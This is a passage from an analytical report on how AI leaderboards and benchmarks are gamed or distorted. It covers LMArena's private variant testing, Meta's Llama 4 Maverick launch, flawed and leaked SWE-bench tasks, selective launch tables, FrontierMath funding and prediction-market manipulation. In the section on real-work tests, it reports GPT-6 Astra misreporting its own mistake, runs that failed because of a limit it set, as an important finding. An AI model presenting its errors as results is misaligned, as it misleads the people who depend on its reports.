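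Different texts give different results for this simulation, so none of the numbers is a safe summary of the audit. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note, disputes a gain of 100 points from 20 variants. In a revised version of the paper, the summary of findings gives about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main discussion gives about 50 points from 20. These figures cannot both describe the same simulation, because testing more variants cannot lower the expected best score. The appendix repeats the 50-point figure, so the 100 is probably left over from an earlier draft. The abstract of the version accepted by the NeurIPS conference and the conference slides give no figure.

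LMArena ran its own simulation, starting from real Arena data, and found a gain of about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. It concluded that the auditors had overstated the effect about tenfold. But LMArena simulated identical variants, so all of its gain came from luck. The auditors simulated variants that differed in how much voters liked them, so their gain also included the benefit of finding a better one.

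The audit's appendix supplies numbers that make it possible to separate the two. It supposes that variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 3,000 votes per variant, random error adds a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. The scores that the developer sees therefore have a spread of

√(20² + 6.3²) ≈ 21 points

About 91% of the winner's lead, or 20²/(20² + 6.3²), reflects real preference. The table shows the average gain in points, calculated with the expected-maximum formula from the discussion of clones.

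| Variants tested | Gain if identical (all luck) | Gain if they differ | Part of that gain due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 3 |
| 20 | 12 | 39 | 4 |
| 50 | 14 | 47 | 4 |

Luck contributes less when the variants differ because the winner is usually one that voters actually prefer. These figures are slightly lower than the appendix's, which come from an approximation that overestimates when there are so few variants.

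On these assumptions, luck adds only a few points, as LMArena said, but the auditors were also right that a developer with 20 attempts gains far more. The scores of Meta's 27 variants would show whether the assumed 20-point spread is realistic, but they remain private.

LMArena said that most of the gain was not a flaw, because helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is a good answer for readers who want to know how much people like the released model, since a score based on real preferences describes it correctly. It is less satisfying for a rival developer that didn't know it could make more than one attempt. In one case the auditors simulated, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer could choose among several variants.

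Readers are also worse off if Arena's voters like something that matters little in use, such as a friendlier tone. A developer that tests 27 variants can then find the one that best suits those voters, and new votes will still favor it, however many are collected.

### Published scores and fresh votes

LMArena's other defence was that it published scores only for models people could use. In its introduction to the platform, it said that any model a developer eventually released would get a public score. Under this rule, a developer could not advertise the score of a variant nobody could try, as long as the released model was the one visitors had tested. Singh and colleagues objected that nothing guaranteed the two were the same, and the launch of Llama 4 gave them an example. The rule also left readers unaware of how many variants had scored worse, as when a bond issuer publishes only its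 best rating.

LMArena added that new votes keep arriving after release, so the effect of a lucky start goes to zero. That is true over a long enough period, but LMArena also wrote that it had been listing pre-tested models once they had 2,000 votes, counted from the beginning of testing. A model's first listed score could therefore rest on the same votes that had led its developer to choose it. The highest-scoring of 27 identical variants with 2,000 votes each would start about 16 points too high, and about 8 of those points would remain after another 2,000 votes, when the launch publicity might already be over.

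### Who receives the contests and the questions

A developer that runs its own model for the site can record every question the model receives, and Singh and colleagues argued that these questions were valuable training data. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had received 62.8%, 68 times the combined share of the Allen Institute for AI, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley.

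These percentages estimate the share of questions each developer's models received, not how many the developer kept or used. Developers whose models ran on another company's computers had less access to the data. They could use public data or ask Chatbot Arena for 20% of the data involving their models.

The shares were unequal because developers had different numbers of variants and because the site chose some models more often than others. When Cohere went from one hidden variant to three, the share of questions it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. To compare how often the site chose each developer's models, the auditors used the highest share of a day's contests that any one of those models had reached.

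| Developer | Highest daily share | Contests in that day's sample |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 34.2% | 52 of 152 |
| OpenAI | 34.0% | 34 of 100 |
| xAI | 22.0% | 22 of 100 |
| Meta | 17.9% | 27 of 151 |
| Allen Institute for AI | 3.4% | 6 of 175 |
| Reka | 3.3% | 5 of 151 |

Comparing developers' highest shares favours those with more models on the site, because they have more chances of an unusually high day even if the site treats everyone alike. The auditors criticise the same flaw elsewhere in their paper. Luck cannot explain a difference as large as the one between OpenAI and Reka, but average shares would have been a fairer comparison.

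LMArena replied that it deliberately showed the best models more often, whoever had made them, to give visitors a better experience. The policy that LMArena (2025) published that May gave a new model a sampling weight of 5 until it reached 3,000 votes, a top-ten model a weight of 3, and an ordinary released model a weight of 1. These rules could produce much of the inequality without any favouritism. However, the auditors noted that hidden variants also counted as new models. Each one took contests from older models, so the developers that tested the most also collected the most data.

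The sides also disagreed about how well the leaderboard represented open models. LMArena put their share at 40.9%, disputing the audit's figure of 8.8%. The auditors counted only models with permissive licences as open source and put Llama and Google's Gemma, whose licences carry more conditions, in a separate open-weight category. LMArena counted both groups, so the two percentages measure different things.

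### Training on Arena's data

To test how useful the data were, the auditors trained three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, which is small for 2025. The versions differed only in their training examples, of which Chatbot Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% and 70%. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual material.

The researchers then tested the versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English questions that the Arena team had chosen from visitors' submissions. They used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model.

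| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The gain of up to 112% that the audit claims is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%. The first version lost to the comparison model about three times out of four, while the third won about half the time.

LMArena answered that the result does not apply to Chatbot Arena, where humans vote, because ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a language model. The auditors had chosen ArenaHard because its results had a 98.6% correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking. But that correlation came from models that had not been trained on Arena data for the comparison, and it could weaken once a developer does so, as Goodhart's law suggests. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data helps on Arena-like questions, but the size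 of the gain with human voters is unknown.

The auditors read the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the models had adapted to Arena without improving in general. MMLU is a poor test of this because it measures academic knowledge. A model could learn to write much more helpful answers without knowing more chemistry. A better check would have been to compare the models on ordinary users' questions from a different source. If the third version had won there too, its training would have been an improvement rather than gaming.

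Recent data are particularly useful because some questions recur. In 197,217 single-question conversations from Cohere's records, about 20% of each month's questions, on average, were duplicates. Of the questions from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, and 9% had a near match. Most questions were therefore new, which limits how much a developer could gain by memorising old ones. A developer may gain more from knowing the general mix of subjects and languages.

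### Models that stopped appearing

Chatbot Arena's public code listed 47 retired models. The auditors found that 205 of the 243 models on the leaderboard had averaged ten or fewer contests between 3 March and 23 April 2025, and called these models "silently deprecated". The 205 may include models officially listed as retired. If they include all 47, the site had effectively retired 158 models without notice.

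Chatbot Arena had retired or almost stopped showing 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source ones, compared with 80% of proprietary models. The gap is smaller than the total might suggest, and differences in the models' age or quality could explain some of it.

Retiring a model can distort its score because the Bradley–Terry model treats old and new votes as evidence of the same ability, even if visitors' questions have changed. The share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a multilingual model that left early would have missed the contests that suited it best. In the auditors' simulation, four invented models played 1,000 contests mostly on one task and then 1,000 mostly on another. Removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking.

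A second simulation, with seven invented models and 2,000 contests, restricted which models could meet, and four models ended up in the wrong places in the ranking. If two groups of models never meet, even indirectly through shared opponents, the votes cannot be used to compare their strength. The auditors did not show that retiring models had changed the order on the real leaderboard, which had far more votes and many more connections between models.

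### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations, and Arena has fully adopted only one of them.

| Recommendation | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every variant's score and forbid withdrawal | Developers see private results and may withdraw unreleased models |
| Set a public limit on variants, such as three per developer | Several variants allowed, within the system's capacity |
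| Retire the weakest 30% within each type of model | Arena decides, with examples of possible reasons |
| Choose the pairs whose results are most uncertain | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | A public list exists |

The fourth recommendation was to adopt a method that Arena's founders, Chiang and colleagues, had proposed, which is to choose the pairs of models for which another vote would most reduce uncertainty. The auditors saw no sign that the site did this. Arena now says that it reweights votes so that scores stay unbiased however often each model appears. Reweighting can correct for unequal numbers of contests, but a model that visitors no longer see still gets no votes on new kinds of question.

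Arena addressed the role of luck by labelling scores. In May 2025 LMArena said it would mark a model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release, but only if more than ten models had been privately tested in parallel, so a developer that tested exactly ten would have avoided the label. The current policy marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until it has "enough fresh votes". It does not specify how many votes are enough or whether Arena then discards the votes from before the release.

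That matters more now because Arena may treat a rating as stable after 1,000 votes, although it says it usually collects more. The highest rating among 27 identical variants would be about 22 points too high after 1,000 votes each, compared with about 13 after 3,000. Arena can also discard early votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes cast since July 1. Its changelog lists the change without a reason.

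Arena has also tightened its rules on whether tested models match released ones. Under its policy as of April 2026, a developer that wants a public score before launch must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The developer must also release the model within two weeks of the score and keep it available to Arena for at least 30 days. If the released version differs, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it.

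Arena has scaled back its commitment to open data. In 2025, LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July of that year, so that anyone could reproduce it. Under its current policy, it promises to share only "a fraction of the data".

No one appears to have published a repeat of the audit. Hays and colleagues and Xu and colleagues have since studied how luck affects leaderboards, but neither counted the developers testing hidden models. A few thousand contests would be enough for a new count if the models' answers still identified their makers. One of Amazon's hidden models named its maker in only three answers in 2025, and a developer that wanted to avoid detection could train its models never to reveal who made them.

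Arena already knows who submitted each model, so it does not have to identify developers by querying the models. It could publish the number of variants tested before each release, along with the released model's scores from votes cast before and after launch. Scores should hold up after launch if private testing mostly finds models that voters prefer, but fall if it mostly selects lucky variants, with larger drops for developers that tested many.

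## Case reports from model launches and fixed benchmarks

Meta's launch of Llama 4 Maverick is the best-documented case of a developer advertising a rank earned by a different model from the one it released. Journalists and the leaderboard's operator published enough at the time to trace the events almost day by day.

### Llama 4 Maverick

On 5 April 2025 Meta released two open-weight models, Scout and the larger Maverick. Its announcement, which Willison reproduced, gave an LMArena score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick, which was different from the version people could download. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that this score put Maverick in second place, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that other Meta material described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality".

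Reports differ on how openly Meta disclosed this. The Verge wrote that Meta had acknowledged the difference in fine print. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the entry had "Experimental" in its name, but that Meta had not pointed out that the result didn't apply to the free model. A careful reader could have worked this out, though even Willison, who follows model releases closely, told The Verge that he was impressed by the second-place ranking and regretted not reading the small print.

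Two days after the release, LMArena said Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It published more than 2,000 of the contests and promised to test the public version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the experimental version's answers were long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons. That version dropped from second to fifth when LMArena corrected for length and formatting, a method it calls style control. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model* reported that the released version was in 32nd place by 12 April, behind older models such as GPT-4o.

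The drop of thirty places exaggerates the difference between the two versions, because many models had nearly equal scores. Style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, lowered the experimental version by only three places, so voters probably also liked something else about it, perhaps its tone.

Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". LMArena's rules did not explicitly forbid customised entries. The 27 private variants that auditors attributed to Meta had also given the company many chances to learn what voters liked.

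Some people also alleged that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, called this "simply not true" and blamed the models' uneven quality on services that were still adjusting how they ran the models. Low early scores sometimes had innocent causes. Artificial Analysis, for example, had not been accepting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". When it began accepting them, it raised Scout's score on its Intelligence Index from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50.

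In a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged*. LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was upset and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

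LeCun held a senior post at Meta, but he had said that he had almost nothing to do with the company's language models after the first Llama. He was also leaving to start a company based on a rival approach, which gave him some reason to be harsh. His remark fits what was already known about LMArena. It could also mean that Meta switched models on other benchmarks, but he did not name any in the published quotations. Those quotations do not support the allegation that Meta trained on test questions. It is established that Meta advertised the rank of a specially tuned version it had not released, but not who decided to do so or whether they expected readers to confuse that version with the released one.

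### The life of SWE-bench Verified

Fixed benchmarks can have faulty tasks and leaked answers, even though they have no voters to please. In SWE-bench, released in 2023, a model gets a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and has to change the code. Hidden tests then check whether the change fixes the problem without breaking anything else.

OpenAI suspected that many of the tasks in SWE-bench were unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of them. Three people checked each task, and one serious objection was enough to remove it. This process removed 68.3% of the tasks, mostly because the hidden tests could fail a correct solution. In August 2024, OpenAI and the benchmark's creators published 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

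GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the reviewers had removed impossible ones. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks, because they came from public code.

Developers nevertheless made the benchmark a standard part of their launches. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) writes that its scores appear alongside OpenAI's and Anthropic's other headline results, and also in sales presentations and trade coverage. He also cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs, which found that outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. The survey doesn't show how often a different score would have changed the choice.

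The developers also used different subsets of the benchmark's 500 tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by a research organisation that runs its own tests of AI models, GPT-5's score covered 477 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's covered 489. Some tasks did not run reliably on every company's computers. A model that solves 358 of 477 tasks scores 75.1%. On the full set, it could score between 71.6%, if it failed the 23 missing tasks, and 76.2%, if it solved them. Leaving out tasks normally changes a score much less than this. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks, and calculated that this would change GPT-5 Mini's score by only 0.1 percentage points.

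By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. To find out whether the remaining failures were the models' fault, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults:

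| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demanded one particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests checked for features the task did not mention | 18.8% |
| Other problems | 5.1% |

One task, for example, could be solved in many ways, but its tests worked only if the solution contained a function called get_annotation, a name the task never mentioned.

OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score 83.6%, less than three points above the record. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10% and now grades the benchmark "Flawed".

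A model that had memorized the original code could still pass the faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required an edit_only parameter that the task description did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning included a note that this parameter had appeared in a later version of the software. On such tasks, remembering the code helps more than skill does, so an equally capable model that had not seen the code would rank lower.

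OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about every task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original solution or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini could do this when given only a task's ID. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used a second model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

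This is convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks. OpenAI did not report how many, so nobody can correct the scores for this exposure. A developer that trains on public code will pick up these solutions unless it works to remove them, so the models' having seen the tasks isn't evidence of cheating. OpenAI competes with the other two developers whose models it tested, but it reported the same problem in its own model.

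OpenAI stopped publishing SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Within eight months, the best result on Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026 OpenAI audited those tasks too, found about 30% of them broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

### Choices in launch tables

A developer can also present accurate scores in a flattering way, most simply by choosing the benchmarks and the rivals. Ganhotra points to OpenAI's April 2026 launch of GPT-5.5, when the company reported a score of 73.1% on a benchmark called "Expert-SWE (Internal)" and compared it only with its previous model's 68.5%. Anthropic likewise compared Claude Opus 4.7 only with its predecessor on an internal coding test. Outsiders cannot run these tests. A comparison with an older model can still help existing customers decide whether to upgrade, but it can't show how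 the new model compares with competitors' models.

OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra quotes praise from Cognition, a customer, based on Cognition's internal benchmark. Cognition has a commercial reason to test models carefully, but OpenAI chose which customers to quote, and readers cannot know how many others were less impressed.

Developers sometimes add warnings to their benchmark scores. The GPT-5.5 announcement included a note beside its SWE-bench Pro score that laboratories had seen evidence of memorisation, and Anthropic's launch of Opus 4.7 had a similar footnote. These warnings help readers who see them, but the Llama 4 case suggests that many people don't read footnotes.

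Models often do better when they can work for longer, so a score obtained with a lot of computing may not describe what customers get at an ordinary price. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task, and that its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. The reported times show that the gain did not come from longer runs.

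The scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and decides what happens after each step, can matter even more. On an easier version of SWE-bench, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. If one company's model is run with a carefully built scaffold and its rival's with a basic one, a table of their scores compares the scaffolds as well as the models.

Several attempts per task can raise a score for a purely arithmetical reason. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

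1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in four attempts is about 94%. On real benchmarks the gain is smaller, because models solve some tasks every time and others never. Customers benefit only if the system can identify a correct answer among the four. A results table should therefore state how many attempts the model had and how the final answer was chosen.

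When a product combines two models, its score may reflect the answers of both. Anthropic said at the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 that added safeguards might cause some sensitive requests to fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, ProPakistani reported. That month Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, a site for sharing open-weight models, complained about Artificial Analysis's comparisons and was told that Artificial Analysis compares services.

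This is a reasonable answer for customers, who pay for whatever the service returns. It is less helpful for someone choosing an open-weight model to run on their own computers, because the download doesn't include the extra systems that a company may have built around a competing model. Anyone who publishes a ranking of services should label it as one and list what each service includes.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

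Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with under 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed only after that announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for it had not known.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, admitted in January 2025 that the organisation should have been more open. He said its agreement with OpenAI had prevented disclosure until around the o3 announcement. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions, except for a set Epoch AI was holding back for independent checks. OpenAI had agreed orally not to train on them.

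There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this promise. The released o3 later scored about 10% in Epoch AI's own test, but it was a different model from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and the two tests used different problems and amounts of computing. The lower score therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's original figure was false.

The disclosure still mattered, because a reader who knew that one developer had paid for the test and could see the answers would have had reason to wait for an independent result. The problem writers, had they known, might also have declined to contribute or asked for stricter terms. Keeping problems private protects a benchmark from accidental leaks, but outsiders then have to trust the few organisations with access.

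### Rank and performance at work

Epoch AI also compares models on its own employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tests models on designing graphics, planning research and other jobs, and grades them by the standards that apply to staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Staff would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if a person had submitted it.

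In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra was 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, with roughly equal scores.

Such a gap can arise even if neither developer has gamed anything, because equal totals can hide different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that, in the previous generation, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable by 164 to 167 in software engineering. A company that writes a lot of software and does little mathematics would reasonably prefer the model with the lower total.

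Benchmarks also favour tasks that a computer can grade, while much office work depends on judgement. In one of the October tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment in which it set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A test of whether its code ran would probably have missed the mistake.

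Chance may explain part of the 17 points. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October test had only 11 tasks. If the difference between two models typically varied by 25 points from task to task, the average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points (25/√11). Luck alone would then be unlikely to produce a 17-point gap, but the true gap could easily be 10 or 25 points.

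Another set of work tasks produced a different leader. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but described it as bad at software engineering. Epoch AI's result is therefore better evidence about work like its own than about work in general.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that developers sometimes train models for benchmarks, much as schools prepare students for an exam. This could also widen the gap. To distinguish it from the innocent explanations, researchers would need a test that resembles the benchmark but that no developer has seen. A model trained for the benchmark should do much worse on the new test, while one that is simply better at mathematics than at office work should do about as well on both.

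### Audit trails and what they cost

Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard include an audit trail. Alongside the scores, the publisher would report how people checked the tasks, what they removed, what unstated requirements the tests contain, how it looked for leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, each model would get a second score on that part. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks.

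With such a trail, a buyer in 2025 could have seen how much of a SWE-bench Verified score came from doubtful tasks. OpenAI's audits provided part of that trail, but according to Ganhotra, it published its findings on the two benchmarks without labels for individual tasks. Other people therefore couldn't recalculate the rankings with the faulty tasks removed.

Reviewing benchmark tasks is expensive. Creating SWE-bench Verified took at least 5,097 reviews (1,699 × 3), and the 2026 audit took at least 828 more (138 × 6). Assuming half an hour per review, that would be nearly 3,000 hours of skilled work. A large developer can afford this far more easily than a university group, so a strict rule might leave benchmark-making to companies that compete on the results.

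Each of the roughly 82 faulty tasks had passed three reviewers in 2024. Some faults become visible only when a strong model keeps failing the same task, so an audit trail has to be updated as models improve.

Publishing the details also creates a risk of gaming. If a ranker reveals that a test requires a function called get_annotation, developers can train their models to include it. The ranker could publish the details only for retired tasks. It could also let an independent auditor see them in confidence, although readers would then have to trust the auditor.

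Epoch AI has begun to do some of this from outside. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced Epoch's Benchmark Reviews, which give readers a common source of information on benchmark quality. In a later round, Epoch graded one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", and could not judge another four because it had too little information. Those four cases support Ganhotra's rule, since an outside reviewer can't supply records that a benchmark's makers never published.

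### Which cases come to light

These cases are a poor guide to how often developers game rankings. The Maverick affair became public partly because Meta had released the model's weights and described the experimental version in its documents. A developer that disclosed nothing and offered its model only through its own service would have been harder to catch. The contamination of SWE-bench Verified became public because OpenAI looked for it and published its findings. Few articles cover launches in which the tested and released models matched, or in which nobody checked.

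Motives are even harder to find. In the Temple case, prosecutors had an email that pointed to the motive. There is no comparable evidence for Llama 4. LeCun's interview comes closest, but he was describing other people's decisions months later. There is usually no public record of why a company left a rival or a benchmark out of its launch table. It may have wanted to hide a weak result, or the test may have been too expensive to run in time.

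## Prediction markets on AI labs as signals that can be moved

Leaderboards and launch tables report how models have already performed, while a prediction market puts a price on which lab will be ahead later. News outlets have begun to publish these prices routinely. Polymarket has an arrangement with Dow Jones that covers *The Wall Street Journal*, *Barron's* and MarketWatch, and its rival Kalshi has partnerships with CNN, CNBC and Fox, according to Ibrahim and Zaki. These prices come from whoever chose to trade, and one person with enough money can change them, though readers may take them for something like poll results.

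### Why someone would trade at a loss

A trader who wants only profit buys a contract when its price is lower than the chance that it will pay out. A manipulator has some use for the price itself. Suppose a contract on a company trades at 30 cents, and 30% is the right probability. Someone buys 10,000 contracts, uses up the cheapest offers, pays 35 cents on average and leaves the displayed price at 40 cents. If each winning contract pays a dollar, then

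expected loss = number of contracts × (average price paid − true probability)

which here is $500. The buyer has to put up $3,500 and loses all of it if the company fails to win, but gains $6,500 if it does win. Buying at these prices makes sense for someone who expects a displayed 40% to bring more than $500 worth of publicity or support.

Election campaigns offer the clearest motive for moving market prices. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, point out that some donors give only to candidates who seem able to win, so a partisan's trading losses could bring in several times as much in contributions. Giberson, in *More on Prediction Market Manipulation*, describes a candidate for the US Congress who openly asked visitors to his website to show their support by buying his shares on a play-money market. In a laboratory experiment reported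 in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues gave some traders a stake in what outside observers would forecast from the prices, and those traders tried to move the prices.

An AI developer could have a similar motive, because customers choosing a long-term supplier, or engineers choosing an employer, may prefer the company that traders expect to lead.

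### Why a false price may correct itself

The classic reply is that manipulators lose money to better-informed traders. In the example above, a trader who knows that the true probability is 30% can sell at 40 cents and expect to make 10 cents per contract. If finding out the true probability costs $800 in research, the research is profitable once the trader can sell more than 8,000 contracts at that price, and a manipulator who keeps buying makes those sales possible.

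*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a mathematical model of a manipulator who wants the price to be close to a target that the other traders don't know. Those traders can allow for the manipulator's average target, so the average has no effect on the price, but they can't predict departures from it. Informed traders profit from the mistakes these departures create. More uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average, because it raises the reward for being informed.

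*Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, compares manipulators with noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to a contract's value. It argues that a real-money market should become more accurate as the number of wealthy people known to want to manipulate it grows.

The argument holds only if informed traders have enough money and notice the mistake soon enough. It also concerns average accuracy, while a manipulator seeking publicity may need a false price to last only until a journalist quotes it. A laboratory experiment that Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter published in 2006 supported the reassuring view, but *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) presented laboratory evidence against it.

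### Attacks on election markets

Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, looked for lasting effects of manipulation in three real markets. On 15 October 2004, the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election at TradeSports, an online exchange, fell from 54 to 10 in three minutes. TradeSports confirmed that a single investor's trades had caused the drop. Within three minutes of the attack ending, the loss was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The price had taken about 45 minutes to recover from a 13-point fall the previous month.

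The October trader invested about $20,000 and would have lost a little over 10% by buying the contracts back straight away. Rhode and Strumpf note that the attack received wide press coverage, and that a full-page advertisement in *The Wall Street Journal*, one of the papers that covered it, would have cost $200,000. By that measure the attack was a cheap success. But an advertiser chooses the message, and the press also reported that one large trader was behind the fall, so it's doubtful that readers came away thinking Bush was in trouble.

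Betting on elections was a much larger business in New York between 1880 and 1944. In 1916 people bet $158 million in 2000 prices, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Party operatives bet openly, and each side accused the other of buying better odds. Democrats claimed in 1916 that their opponents were sending money to Wall Street to make Woodrow Wilson look weak to farmers who followed the betting. After alleged attempts like this to move the odds, prices usually returned to near their old level within days. It is hard to know how prices would have moved without the bets, since a campaign might also have bet because it had good news.

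Rhode and Strumpf therefore ran a small experiment in 2000. They placed random bets in the Iowa Electronic Markets, a university-run exchange, amounting to about 2% of all trading in its presidential markets. Prices typically recovered within a few hours.

Rothschild and Sethi obtained every transaction in the 2012 presidential market at Intrade, the largest exchange for betting on that election. One anonymous account had placed more than a third of all the money bet on Mitt Romney to win. It kept large orders open to buy Romney contracts and sell Obama ones, and the price could not move until other traders had filled those orders. On election day, Intrade's price barely changed for several hours, while prices on Betfair, a British exchange, moved sharply. The orders disappeared just as voting ended in Colorado, the last swing state to close its polls, and Intrade's price jumped to match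 Betfair's.

The account lost $6.9 million, which could be the result of manipulation or of sincere bets by a rich and overconfident Romney supporter. Most traders in this market were partisan, and 87% never switched sides. The timing of the orders fits manipulation better, since they stopped when there were no more swing-state voters to encourage. But a sincere believer might also have given up around then as results came in.

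The expected cost was probably far below $6.9 million. In the last months of the campaign, Obama's price was 5 to 10 points lower on Intrade than on Betfair. The account traded roughly 2.06 million contracts, each worth $10 if it won. If Betfair's price was right and the gap applied to all of these contracts, the account overpaid by about $1 million to $2 million. Other traders could have profited from the gap by betting on opposite sides at the two exchanges, but they would have had to deposit money at both and deal in two currencies. For months, nobody put in enough money to close the gap.

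### Random shocks on Manifold

In historical cases, nobody can observe what the price would have been without the attack. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, addressed this by making random bets in 817 markets on Manifold, where users trade in a currency called mana. At the time, users could turn 100 mana into a one-dollar donation to charity. Many of the markets concerned AI and how fast it would develop.

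On Manifold a program called an automated market maker holds a reserve of "yes" and "no" shares and trades with anyone who wants to. In the standard case,

price of yes = no shares / (no shares + yes shares)

and each trade must leave the product of the two reserves unchanged. If the program starts with 1,000 shares of each kind, the price is 50%. A trader who spends about 105.5 mana on yes shares leaves it with 1,105.5 no shares and 904.5 yes shares. The price is now 55%, and the trader holds about 201 yes shares. Moving this market five points has cost little more than a dollar.

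The researchers bought enough shares to raise the price by five points in one randomly chosen group of markets, lowered it by five points in a second group, and left a third alone. This created a 10-point gap between the first two groups. If other traders had fully corrected the prices, the gap would have closed. The gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Among markets still open after 60 days, the gap was 5.9 points.

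Their model suggests why prices don't fully return to their earlier level after a shock. Someone who thinks a price is too high will sell, but a cautious trader with limited money stops before the price has fully corrected. Other traders treat the new price as evidence and change their minds. In a simulation with 11 traders who ignored the price when forming their beliefs, only about 40% of the shock went away. None of it went away when traders adopted the market price as their own belief.

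Some markets resisted better than others. The table gives the share of the shock that had disappeared after a week.

| Feature of the market | Markets with it | Markets without it |
|---|---|---|
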